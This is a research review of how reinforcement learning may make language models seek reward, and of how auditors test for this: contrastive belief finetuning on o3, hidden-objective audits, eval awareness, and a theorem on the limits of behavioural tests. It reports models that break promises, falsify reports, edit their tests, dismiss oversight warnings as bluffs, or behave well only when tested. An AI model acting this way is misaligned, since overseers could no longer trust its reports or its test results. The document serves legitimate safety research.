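Other things besides reward-seeking also transfer well. A third commenter pointed out that arithmetic probably does. The intended goal may also be general, since "do what the user asked" applies to as many tasks as "do what the grader wants". OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios designed to reward beneficial traits improved behavior on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training. Variety should help any motive that works broadly, so the toy model's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that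 reward-seeking earns more reward than other general motives.

A commenter and the essay's author also disagreed about what counts as reward-seeking. Suppose developers reward a health assistant according to the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. The assistant could seize control of its own reward signal, or it could force the user to exercise forever. The commenter asked whether the essay meant to distinguish these cases. The author replied that it was instead meant to distinguish a model that thinks about the grading process and optimizes for it from one that merely takes actions that earn high reward. By that definition, a reward-seeker could behave well, for example by asking what a good grader would reward, so more reward-seeking in the toy model doesn't necessarily mean more harm. The commenter objected that this distinction conflates whether a model plans ahead with whether it treats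 the grading process as something it can manipulate.

*Physics of RL* presents no training results to support its claim about variety. It proposes testing the claim by creating tasks on which reasoning about reward gives a language model a known advantage, fine-tuning the model to reason that way some of the time, and checking whether a weaker starting tendency is enough when there are more environments.

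### Measuring how a trait spreads

To test such claims, researchers need a way to measure why a trait becomes more common in training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows one from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Let $s$ be how strongly an answer shows the trait, let $w$ be the factor by which a training update multiplies the probability of that answer, and let $\Delta s$ be any change in the answer's own score. The average of $w$ is 1, because probabilities still sum to 1 after the update. The change in the average trait is then

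$$\Delta \bar s = \mathrm{Cov}(w, s) + \mathrm{E}[w\,\Delta s].$$

The first term, selection, is positive if the answers that show the trait become more likely. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the score of the same answer, which can happen when the trait is an activation inside the network.

For example, suppose a model reasons about its grader in 20% of its answers. Those answers succeed 90% of the time and the others 60%, so the overall success rate is 66%. Suppose an update then multiplies the probability of each successful answer by 1.17 and of each failed answer by 0.67. Answers that reason about the grader become more likely by an average factor of $0.9 \times 1.17 + 0.1 \times 0.67 = 1.12$, and their share rises from 20% to 22.4%. This increase is due entirely to selection, because the update changes only how likely each answer is and leaves its content the same.

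The equation doesn't require the trait to cause success. If the model happened to use more bullet points when it reasoned about the grader, bullet points would become more common along with that reasoning. Training reinforced "go right" in CoinRun in the same way, because going right always went together with getting the coin.

*Trait Hitchhiking* tested the equation on a language model learning to solve school mathematics problems. The traits were features from a sparse autoencoder, and the experimenters kept the twelfth layer's representation of any given answer fixed, so the transmission term was zero. Over 20 training steps, the equation accurately accounted for the features' changes. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it rose or fell, but the size and course of the change differed between features. The features also leveled off early while the model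 kept improving at the problems, so one can't simply extrapolate from the first few steps.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a separate framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can compare and test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. Van der Weij and colleagues verified the framework in experiments on several models and training pipelines. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

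When total computation is fixed, adding environments leaves less training for each task-specific skill. If developers run 10,000 updates across 10 environments, each skill gets 1,000 updates, but across 1,000 environments each gets only 10. A motive that helps in every environment gets all 10,000 in both cases. In practice, developers may add computation along with environments, which would give the specific skills more time to catch up.

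The experiments on traits do not directly test the prediction about variety. Even if a framework correctly explains the changes in one training run, the prediction can still fail, because it also depends on how much reward-seeking helps in the added environments and how well it transfers. Testing the prediction would take several runs that differ only in variety.

### Several motives with the same reward

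Even if variety does favor broad motives, it may not favor one of them over another. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from the idea that training strengthens whatever motives lead to rewarded behavior. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* builds on it and describes three families of motive that all produce approximately the behavior that training selects for:

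- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something closely tied to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want something else in the long run, and seek selection as a means to it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives that together lead to the same behavior.

All three can pass any number of graded environments, as long as they understand what the grading favors. Adding a level with a misplaced coin can't resolve this case of goal-environment ambiguity, because a reward-seeker and a schemer that wants to survive training will both go for the coin there too. Minimax-regret training has the same problem, since neither agent has any regret under the reward the developers measure.

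According to Redwood Research, the outcome then depends on "implicit priors", meaning properties of the motives other than the reward they earn. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have a single aim that applies everywhere, which may help them in varied training, while a kludge needs another piece for every new kind of task. But a schemer must keep checking whether seeking selection still serves its long-term aim. In training it always does, so the extra reasoning never affects the schemer's behavior and may gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all, because developers have techniques that may let well-intentioned motives earn almost as much reward.

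### How much the starting point decides

Geodesic, a research group, argues that the mix of motives a model has before reinforcement learning may settle which one wins. Its toy model has one task and several possible motives. If motive $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ and earns $r_i$, and the average reward is $\bar r$, gradient ascent changes the motive's score by $\pi_i(r_i - \bar r)$ per unit of time. For two motives that both earn the highest reward $r^*$, this gives

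$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = (\pi_1 - \pi_2)(r^* - \bar r).$$

The right side is positive whenever the first motive is more common, so its lead keeps growing. For example, suppose an aligned motive starts at 6%, a misaligned one at 4%, and an ineffective one, which always fails, at 90%. When the ineffective motive has fallen to 1%, the aligned one has risen to about 91% and the misaligned one to about 8%. If the aligned and misaligned motives had swapped starting shares, the misaligned one would have reached about 91% instead.

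In Geodesic's simulations, runs with different starting mixes of the two motives had indistinguishable learning curves in training but behaved differently outside it. When the motives started out equal and each update used a small sample of attempts, some runs ended with one motive and some with the other by chance. Similarly, the preferences of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's yellow-line agents varied with the random seed.

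The argument depends on reward-seeking and the intended goal earning equal reward. Geodesic also simulated a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly, while a hack always works. If hacking was rare at first, the model learned the honest solution, but with enough further training it switched to the hack. In this toy model, gradient ascent with unlimited training always ends at the highest reward, and the starting point only affects how long that takes. Environments in which reward-seeking earns slightly more could therefore make a model reward-seeking even if it initially favored the intended goal.

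Geodesic's model has only one task, so it doesn't cover variety. The group lists an extension to several tasks as future work. The model is still compatible with *Physics of RL*, where the starting probability also matters a great deal. In the simplified case above, 1,000 environments are enough for a tendency that starts at 1% to take over, but not for one that starts at 0.1%. If the rest of the model holds, pretraining that makes reward-seeking ten times rarer would let developers use about ten times as many environments before reward-seeking took over.

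A motive also has to occur before training can strengthen it. As *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out, exploration determines which motives are ever exposed to the reward. The experimental evidence is still limited. Geodesic cites Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned language models on mixed transcripts to give them known mixtures of behavior, then found that reinforcement learning changed the mixtures much as the toy model predicts. These mixtures were artificial, and motives that arise by themselves may behave differently.

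### Varying how the grading works

Varying the grading might separate these motives when varying the tasks doesn't, but doing so during training can strengthen reward-seeking. Suppose half the environments reward short answers and half reward long ones. A model that always favors one length succeeds half the time, while a model that can infer from clues in the task which length the grader prefers always succeeds. The variety therefore creates a 0.5 gap in success rate that favors thinking about the grader. If the instructions stated the desired length, a model could succeed just as often by following them, and the gap would disappear. Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research, reports that models already seem to reason about likely graders across whole distributions of tasks, without a strict line between graded and ungraded ones.

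Careful grading removes the rewards for shortcuts, so a reward-seeker has no advantage over a model that wants to do the task well. But the two then behave alike, so an auditor can't tell from the training record which one the developers have.

Some differences in grading do separate the members of the fitness-seeking family. In standard reinforcement learning, training reinforces an action in proportion to its return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

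$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Redwood Research distinguishes a model whose goal is reward over the whole episode from one whose goal is a high return on its current action. The two behave identically if developers give a single reward at the end, as is common for language models. But suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a model can take a reward of 1 now or wait 30 steps for a reward of 10. The later reward adds only $10 \times 0.9^{30} \approx 0.42$ to the return, so the second model takes the 1, while the first model waits. Training on such choices would favor the second model. Redwood Research thinks this might be the safer of the two, since taking over with a single action would be almost impossible.

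An auditor can vary the grading without training on the results. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this by changing what OpenAI's o3 believed about its grader, and found signs of reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find such signs in the open model Olmo 3. Redwood Research describes a more direct method, an "honest test", in which the auditor truthfully offers a model full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container. A model that cares only about reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it expects the developers never to deploy it. A schemer or a model that wants influence in deployment should decline. The test works only if the model believes the offer.

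Testing models with honest offers also stops working if developers train against the results. A reward-seeker may learn to disbelieve the offers, or training may replace it with an influence-seeker or a schemer, both of which are harder to detect. Training against other evidence of misalignment carries the same risk, so Redwood Research recommends keeping some high-quality checks out of training. A developer who keeps finding misaligned models while racing competitors will be tempted to train on those checks too.

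## Tests of goals in large language models

A language model's environment is the text it receives, together with any tools it can use. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens, too many to list. Long conversations also hardly ever occur twice, so an auditor can't tabulate states and transitions and check a rank condition. Auditors instead pick a few candidate goals and look for environments in which those goals call for different behavior.

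Such environments are especially hard to find when testing for reward-seeking. When a grader rewards what the user wants, a model that tries to satisfy the grader and one that tries to help the user give the same answer. The auditor therefore needs a case where the grader rewards something the user doesn't want, and the model has to believe that the conflict is real.

### Stating the conflict in the prompt

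The easiest way to create a conflict is to describe one in the prompt. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports such a test on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies of the model saved at different points in training. The instructions called for one kind of number, and a hint suggested that another kind would earn a reward. A checkpoint from late in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released o3.

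The late checkpoint followed hints labeled "reward", "score" or "grade", but not ones labeled "cost" or "loss". It also worked out a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to read. The model still sometimes followed hints when told that doing so would be misaligned, or when warned that a human would review its reasoning. It sometimes dismissed that warning as a bluff.

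It is hard to infer a goal from these results, because the model considered many theories about what the prompt was for. In some runs, it may have followed the hint because it thought the developers intended this. Researchers could also make the opposite error and mistake a reward-seeker for a model that serves users, because the two can behave identically when the reward-seeker recognizes the test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives hand-picked examples in which models recognized a stated conflict as a test. One model sided with users because it expected the real graders to reward that.

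### Training in opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about its grader before the test. They used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat a false claim as true. Some documents describe an OpenAI grader that gives higher scores to code with list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. Others describe a second authority that prefers for-loops, which do the same job in more lines. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, with prompts that stated neither preference.

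They had two reasons for training the beliefs into the model instead of stating them in a prompt. First, the claims were often implausible, such as the claim that OpenAI's leadership insists on for-loops, and a model would probably not believe them if it read them in a prompt. Second, a capable model might take a preference stated in a prompt as a sign that it was being tested, and do what it thought the tester wanted. The training documents describe only what each authority prefers and never show a model complying, because a model that read about compliance might just imitate it.

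An earlier version of the test failed because it taught the model about one authority at a time. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law required list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with EU law, so it wrote comprehensions and appeared to serve EU law. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences blocks this inference.

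In the terms used for inverse reinforcement learning, the auditor holds the task fixed and intervenes on the agent's beliefs. This turns an ordinary coding task into a distinguishing environment. One of the tasks requires the model to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and it then has to choose between keeping the promise and completing its assignment. The candidate goals predict different pairs of results:

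| What the model serves | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | Breaks the promise | Keeps the promise |
| OpenAI's leadership | Keeps the promise | Breaks the promise |
| Neither | Same rate as in the other copy | Same rate as in the other copy |

A single copy would not be enough, because a model that breaks its promise in the first condition may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may break promises regardless of what anyone wants.

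### Measuring the difference

For a feature of the model's code, such as list comprehensions, let $p$ be how often it appears in the copy that believes the grader prefers it and the other authority prefers the alternative. Let $q$ be how often it appears in the copy with the opposite beliefs. Højmark and colleagues measure the gap between the two copies in log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

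A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. They use log-odds because a rate that is already close to 0 or 100% has little room to move. A rise from 1% to 5% counts as 1.65 in log-odds, while a rise from 48% to 52% counts as only 0.16, although both are four percentage points. (They also smooth the rates slightly, so that a feature that never appears doesn't give an infinite value.)

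The size of the gap depends on both the model's goal and whether the model recalls the documents during the task. A model that serves the grader but doesn't recall the documents will show no gap. Højmark and colleagues found that models which could answer direct questions about the documents often didn't use the information when they wrote code. They changed the training to make the beliefs more prominent, but recall stayed low in some environments.

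### Checking the test on known goals

Before testing o3, the researchers tried the method on models whose goals they had chosen. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version was trained to please. When the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions, the version trained to please the grader used them 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted them than when users did.

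On three other sets of tasks, the test did less well with the version trained to please users, rating it as slightly favoring the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues point out that the original model already favored the grader, and that this version had learned its goal least thoroughly. It had moved toward users compared with the original model, but an auditor who didn't know its history and had no earlier version for comparison could have drawn the wrong conclusion. The test is more reliable for comparing versions of one model than for determining whom a single model favors.

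Two models from Redwood Research provided a harder check, because Højmark and colleagues had not trained them. Both had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests that scored them. On comprehensions in short Python tasks, the average gap in favor of the grader was 86 percentage points for the gpt-oss-120b version, compared with 33 for the original model. For the Kimi K2.5 version, it was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than editing tests. Redwood Research had independently judged that reward-seeking was weaker in the Kimi model.

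### Results for o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints from the capabilities-focused o3 run, before any safety training. The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Testing three coding-style features, with six pairs of authorities and two directions for each pair, required 36 finetuned models per checkpoint.

The gap in favor of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late checkpoints against every other authority. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The grader's gap grew clearly on short Python tasks and the promise task. It grew less on ordinary programming exercises and on coding tasks with a moral dilemma, where for some pairs of authorities the change was uncertain or the gap shrank slightly.

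The promise task gave the most striking result. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise, based on about 300 runs in each condition, with the gap in log-odds calculated from the rounded percentages:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Changing the model's beliefs about the two authorities multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 at the late checkpoint and about 2 at the early one. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

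Before reading any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise nearly as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion. Most of the gap between the two copies therefore comes from the one that believed the grader rewards honesty. That copy kept its promises even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. So a model that serves its grader can be honest even when its developers supposedly want otherwise. Højmark and colleagues worry that its honesty depends on the grader.

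The change might have occurred simply because the later checkpoints absorbed the documents better. The stable gaps between the other authorities are some evidence against this, but they don't rule it out. If a model slightly favors the grader and is indifferent between users and EU law, better recall will widen the grader's lead and leave the gap between users and EU law at zero. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others, including longer reasoning, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the change. The model's reasoning in some runs also supports their conclusion. In one, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, decided that it was probably being scored on whether the tests passed, and broke its promise.

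All the evidence about o3 comes from one training run, mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. A model may reason about graders when it writes code but not when it chats, and then no single reward function describes it in both settings.

### Why the model serves the grader

A positive gap doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to another goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately include both in their definition of reward-seeking. The difference matters to an auditor because a model that pleases the grader only to protect another goal has no reason to keep doing so once the grader can no longer affect that goal.

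In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a commenter argued that following an obvious reward hint is evidence against long-term plans, because a model with such plans would avoid a crude hack that invites correction. One of the experimenters replied that a model with long-term aims could follow the hint too. They argued that the checkpoint, which had not yet had any safety training, had little reason to expect bad consequences from misbehaving, and that developers rarely respond to this kind of hack with retraining thorough enough to remove a hidden goal.

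The experimenter also doubted that honest offers, such as Redwood Research's offer of full control over the training process, would reveal this model's goals. Almost any prompt that touched on reward led the model to reason at length about the environment's real purpose and about what the developers wanted it to think they wanted. An offer works as a distinguishing environment only if the model believes it. The experimenter thought this checkpoint probably wasn't coherently pursuing a long-term goal, but only because it couldn't yet do long tasks.

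### The attempt to replicate the result on Olmo 3

In December 2026, vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 during a course called ARENA and found no such effect. *Olmo 3* suits this kind of study because its developer, Ai2, publishes its training data and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished model. vigji compared checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. If RLVR generally made models side with their graders, the gap should have been larger after it.

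The two studies differ in their training. Højmark and colleagues studied checkpoints from a run at a leading company, which trains its models extensively on coding and had not yet given these checkpoints any safety training. Before its RLVR stage, Olmo went through one stage of training on example answers and another that trained it to prefer better answers to worse ones. vigji also published the finetuned models as adapters, which are small sets of added weights, whereas Højmark and colleagues retrained all the weights of the o3 checkpoints. Adapters alone can't explain the null result, since the experiments on gpt-oss-120b also used them and produced large gaps.

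Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous. They had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the test worked reliably, so a missing gap could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that it hadn't adopted the beliefs. For example, the version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to edit its tests was known to cheat, but its gap was only 7 percentage points when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions.

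Researchers could resolve the ambiguity by training a version of Olmo to please its grader and checking whether the test detects it. This looks feasible, since *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that learned to cheat on its tasks in a training setup built for the purpose, and became misaligned in other ways. If the test found a large gap in such a model and none in the ordinary Olmo 3, the null result in Olmo 3 would be good evidence that its training did not produce reward-seeking. Until then, the two studies suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model try to please its grader but doesn't always do so.

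### Audits for goals nobody has named

The belief test requires the auditor to name two authorities, so it can't find a goal that the auditor hasn't thought of. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that something they didn't test, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence o3 more than the grader does.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find a model's goal without knowing what to look for. They used synthetic documents to teach a model about supposed flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited flaws that its training had never rewarded exploiting, so it had acquired a general goal of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly. Four teams who knew nothing of this then investigated the model. The three teams with access to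 its weights and training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behavior, and searches of the training data. Because these teams had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which made the difference. But there is a theoretical reason to think the data were valuable. Well-chosen environments quickly narrow down a list of candidate goals, but they can identify the true goal only if it is on the list. Someone who reads thousands of documents about the flaws of reward models will soon add "please the reward model" to the list, without having to guess what connects the odd habits in the model's answers.

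In the later benchmark *AuditBench*, by contrast, varied prompts helped the automated investigator more than access to activations did. The two findings are compatible because varied prompts, like training data, can suggest new hypotheses to the auditor.

In both studies, the researchers also planted what the auditors were looking for, so they could check the auditors' answers. An auditor of an ordinary model has no such check. If the search finds nothing, the model may have no hidden goal, or the auditor may have missed it.

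### How often models recognize tests

Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how a model would behave elsewhere if the model can tell that it is being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* (2026) measures how often the model's written reasoning on five safety benchmarks mentions being tested. The rate was about 1% during pretraining. It rose substantially with training on example answers, collapsed with training on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

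Olmo 3.1 had the same earlier training and reinforcement learning data as Olmo 3, but about three more weeks of RLVR, and it mentioned tests roughly twice as often. In the Olmo 3 family, then, RLVR made the model mention tests more often, but in vigji's experiment it did not make the model side with the grader.

An audit can still give distorted results when the model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that models which say they are being tested appear safer than they otherwise would. But according to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the o3 checkpoints often correctly identified a test of their alignment, reasoned about it at length, and chose the misaligned action anyway.

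Counts of what models write also miss what the models recognize but don't state. They miss some reward-seeking for the same reason. In Højmark and colleagues' tests with conflicts stated in the prompt, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

### A theorem about models that recognize tests

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, no finite set of behavioral tests can single out one hypothesis about a model's alignment. A hypothesis $\theta$ might be "this model follows the safety rules everywhere" or "this model follows them only when it is being tested". Each hypothesis determines a policy $\pi_\theta(a|h,z)$, which is the probability that the model takes action $a$ given the interaction history $h$ and a signal $z$ that carries some information about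 whether the model is being tested. The signal could be a phrase in the prompt or an unusually tidy set of files.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- The auditor observes only a finite set of interactions.
- The possible hypotheses include ones under which the model's behavior depends on $z$.
- At least two hypotheses give the same behavior throughout the tests and different behavior elsewhere.

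For the proof, let $o_i$ be the $i$-th input from the auditor and $a_i$ the model's response. In a set of tests $E$, the probability of an interaction with $t$ rounds is

$$P_\theta(h_t) = \int P(z|E) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(o_i|h_{i-1})\,\pi_\theta(a_i|h_{i-1}, o_i, z)\,dz.$$

The auditor's procedure fixes $P(z|E)$ and $P(o_i|h_{i-1})$, so the hypothesis affects the probability of a record only through $\pi_\theta$. If two hypotheses give the same $\pi_\theta$ for every interaction and signal that can occur in the tests, every possible record has the same probability under both, so no analysis of the records can distinguish them, however many times the auditor repeats the tests.

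The third assumption nearly states the conclusion, so the proof needs little else. In particular, it doesn't require the model to recognize that it is being tested. The theorem also applies to a CoinRun agent that doesn't know it is being tested, if the auditor uses only levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Friedl and colleagues' lemma about training has the same structure, with training environments in place of tests.

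If an agent behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, an auditor can expose any particular wrong goal by adding an environment where pursuing that goal leads to different behavior than pursuing the intended one. For the CoinRun agent, this means moving the coin. But a model that recognizes every possible test can behave well in all of them, however many the auditor adds. Results on recovering a reward function from behavior in several environments don't apply to such a model, because they assume that an agent pursues the same reward in tests as elsewhere.

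Perfect recognition is a much stronger assumption than the theorem's. Like Friedl and colleagues' lemma, the theorem does not establish how likely the bad outcome is.

### Two examples and a bound

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a 10×10 grid that an agent must cross without stepping into lava. Guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts but are present only half the time after deployment. Three agents pass every test. The first avoids lava with or without guardrails. The second relies on the guardrails and fails when they are missing. The third has the goal of minimizing its steps and treats guardrails as a sign that it is being tested, so it takes a risky shortcut when there are few of them. An auditor who removed the guardrails in some tests would expose both unsafe agents, but might need more work to tell which had lost its competence and which was pursuing another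 goal.

Santos-Grueiro also finetuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to behave this way. This model, called "Chameleon", complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly signaled an evaluation, but its behavior diverged when the prompt only implied one, so rewording the prompt was enough to reveal the difference. Creating it took only ordinary supervised training, with no harmful content or unusual capabilities. This shows that such models can exist, but not that they arise without someone building them.

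How much a model's behavior can differ between tests and deployment depends on how well it can tell them apart. Let $R$ be the setting, with tests and deployment equally likely, and let $I(Z;R)$ be the mutual information between the setting and everything the model observes. The model's action depends on the setting only through those observations, so the action can't carry more information about the setting than they do. From this, Santos-Grueiro derives

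$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)},$$

where $V$ is the largest difference between tests and deployment in the probability of any action or set of actions.

Suppose the model's only clue lets it guess the setting correctly 55% of the time, whichever setting it is in. The mutual information is then about 0.005 nats, so the probability of a harmful action can differ between settings by at most about 10 percentage points. If the clue is right 90% of the time, the mutual information is about 0.37 nats and the bound rises to about 86 points, which hardly constrains the model.

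An auditor can lower the bound by making tests resemble real use, for instance by replaying prompts from actual users. If the model could not tell tests from deployment at all, its behavior would have the same distribution in both. The auditor still might not know the model's goal, but could predict what it would do, which is often what matters. However, a bound of 10 percentage points allows a model that never misbehaves in tests to misbehave in 10% of real cases. The most dangerous opportunities, such as real control over a company's servers, are also the hardest to offer safely in a realistic test.

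### Whether trained-in beliefs or activations avoid the problem

The contrastive belief test avoids part of this problem. A reward-seeker that recognizes the coding task as a test will still try to please the grader, and the documents have changed what it thinks will do that. Recognizing the test may even make the gap larger. But a model might also recognize that the beliefs themselves were implanted. Højmark and colleagues found no clear cases of this in their transcripts. In the comments on their summary of the study, though, one of the researchers expected that fake documents might stop working on more capable models, and thought developers could probably train even current models to become highly aware of false facts.

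Santos-Grueiro argues that restoring verifiability requires evidence beyond the model's inputs and outputs. Activations can provide such evidence, since two models that act alike in every test may compute their actions differently. For example, only one of them may represent the fact that it is being tested and use it to choose an action. But recording activations in a finite set of tests doesn't remove the theorem's difficulty, because the proof still works with activations added to the record. Two networks could have identical activations on every tested input and still differ on others if one contains a component that becomes active only outside the tests.

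A network's weights determine what it does on every possible input, so in principle they could help an auditor distinguish between hypotheses that fit the same observed behavior. In practice, nobody can run the network on every input or fully understand its weights, and even in small networks, many explanations pass the same tests. Santos-Grueiro likewise considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects robust alignment rather than a heuristic that works only in the tested setting.

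Anthropic has found signs of unstated reasoning about graders in its models' activations. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor that reads the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 detected such signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including ones where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes could distinguish environments where cheating was easy from ones where it was not, and this distinction grew over training.

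The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which a commenter on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* quotes, also describes interventions on the model's activations. Anthropic's researchers found a direction that represented awareness of a grader and subtracted it while the model worked. This lowered the model's reward and reduced some habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, so the model uses this representation at least to some extent. The researchers saw no serious increase in misaligned behavior and describe the effects as mainly superficial.

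Different tools gave different results on whether the variable was there. A tool that describes activations in words found awareness of graders, especially in coding environments that were easy to exploit, and probes supported this finding. Sparse autoencoders did not detect this awareness. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the autoencoders' dictionary lacked the right features or that they failed to interpret those features. An auditor with only sparse autoencoders might have concluded that the model never thought about its grader.

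The awareness was weaker in deployment than in those training environments, which may partly explain why the model's coding habits differed between the two. But when the researchers made training environments look more like deployment, some of those habits changed considerably while the awareness fell little, if at all. Something else in the model must also respond to the difference between training and deployment, and the researchers had not identified it.
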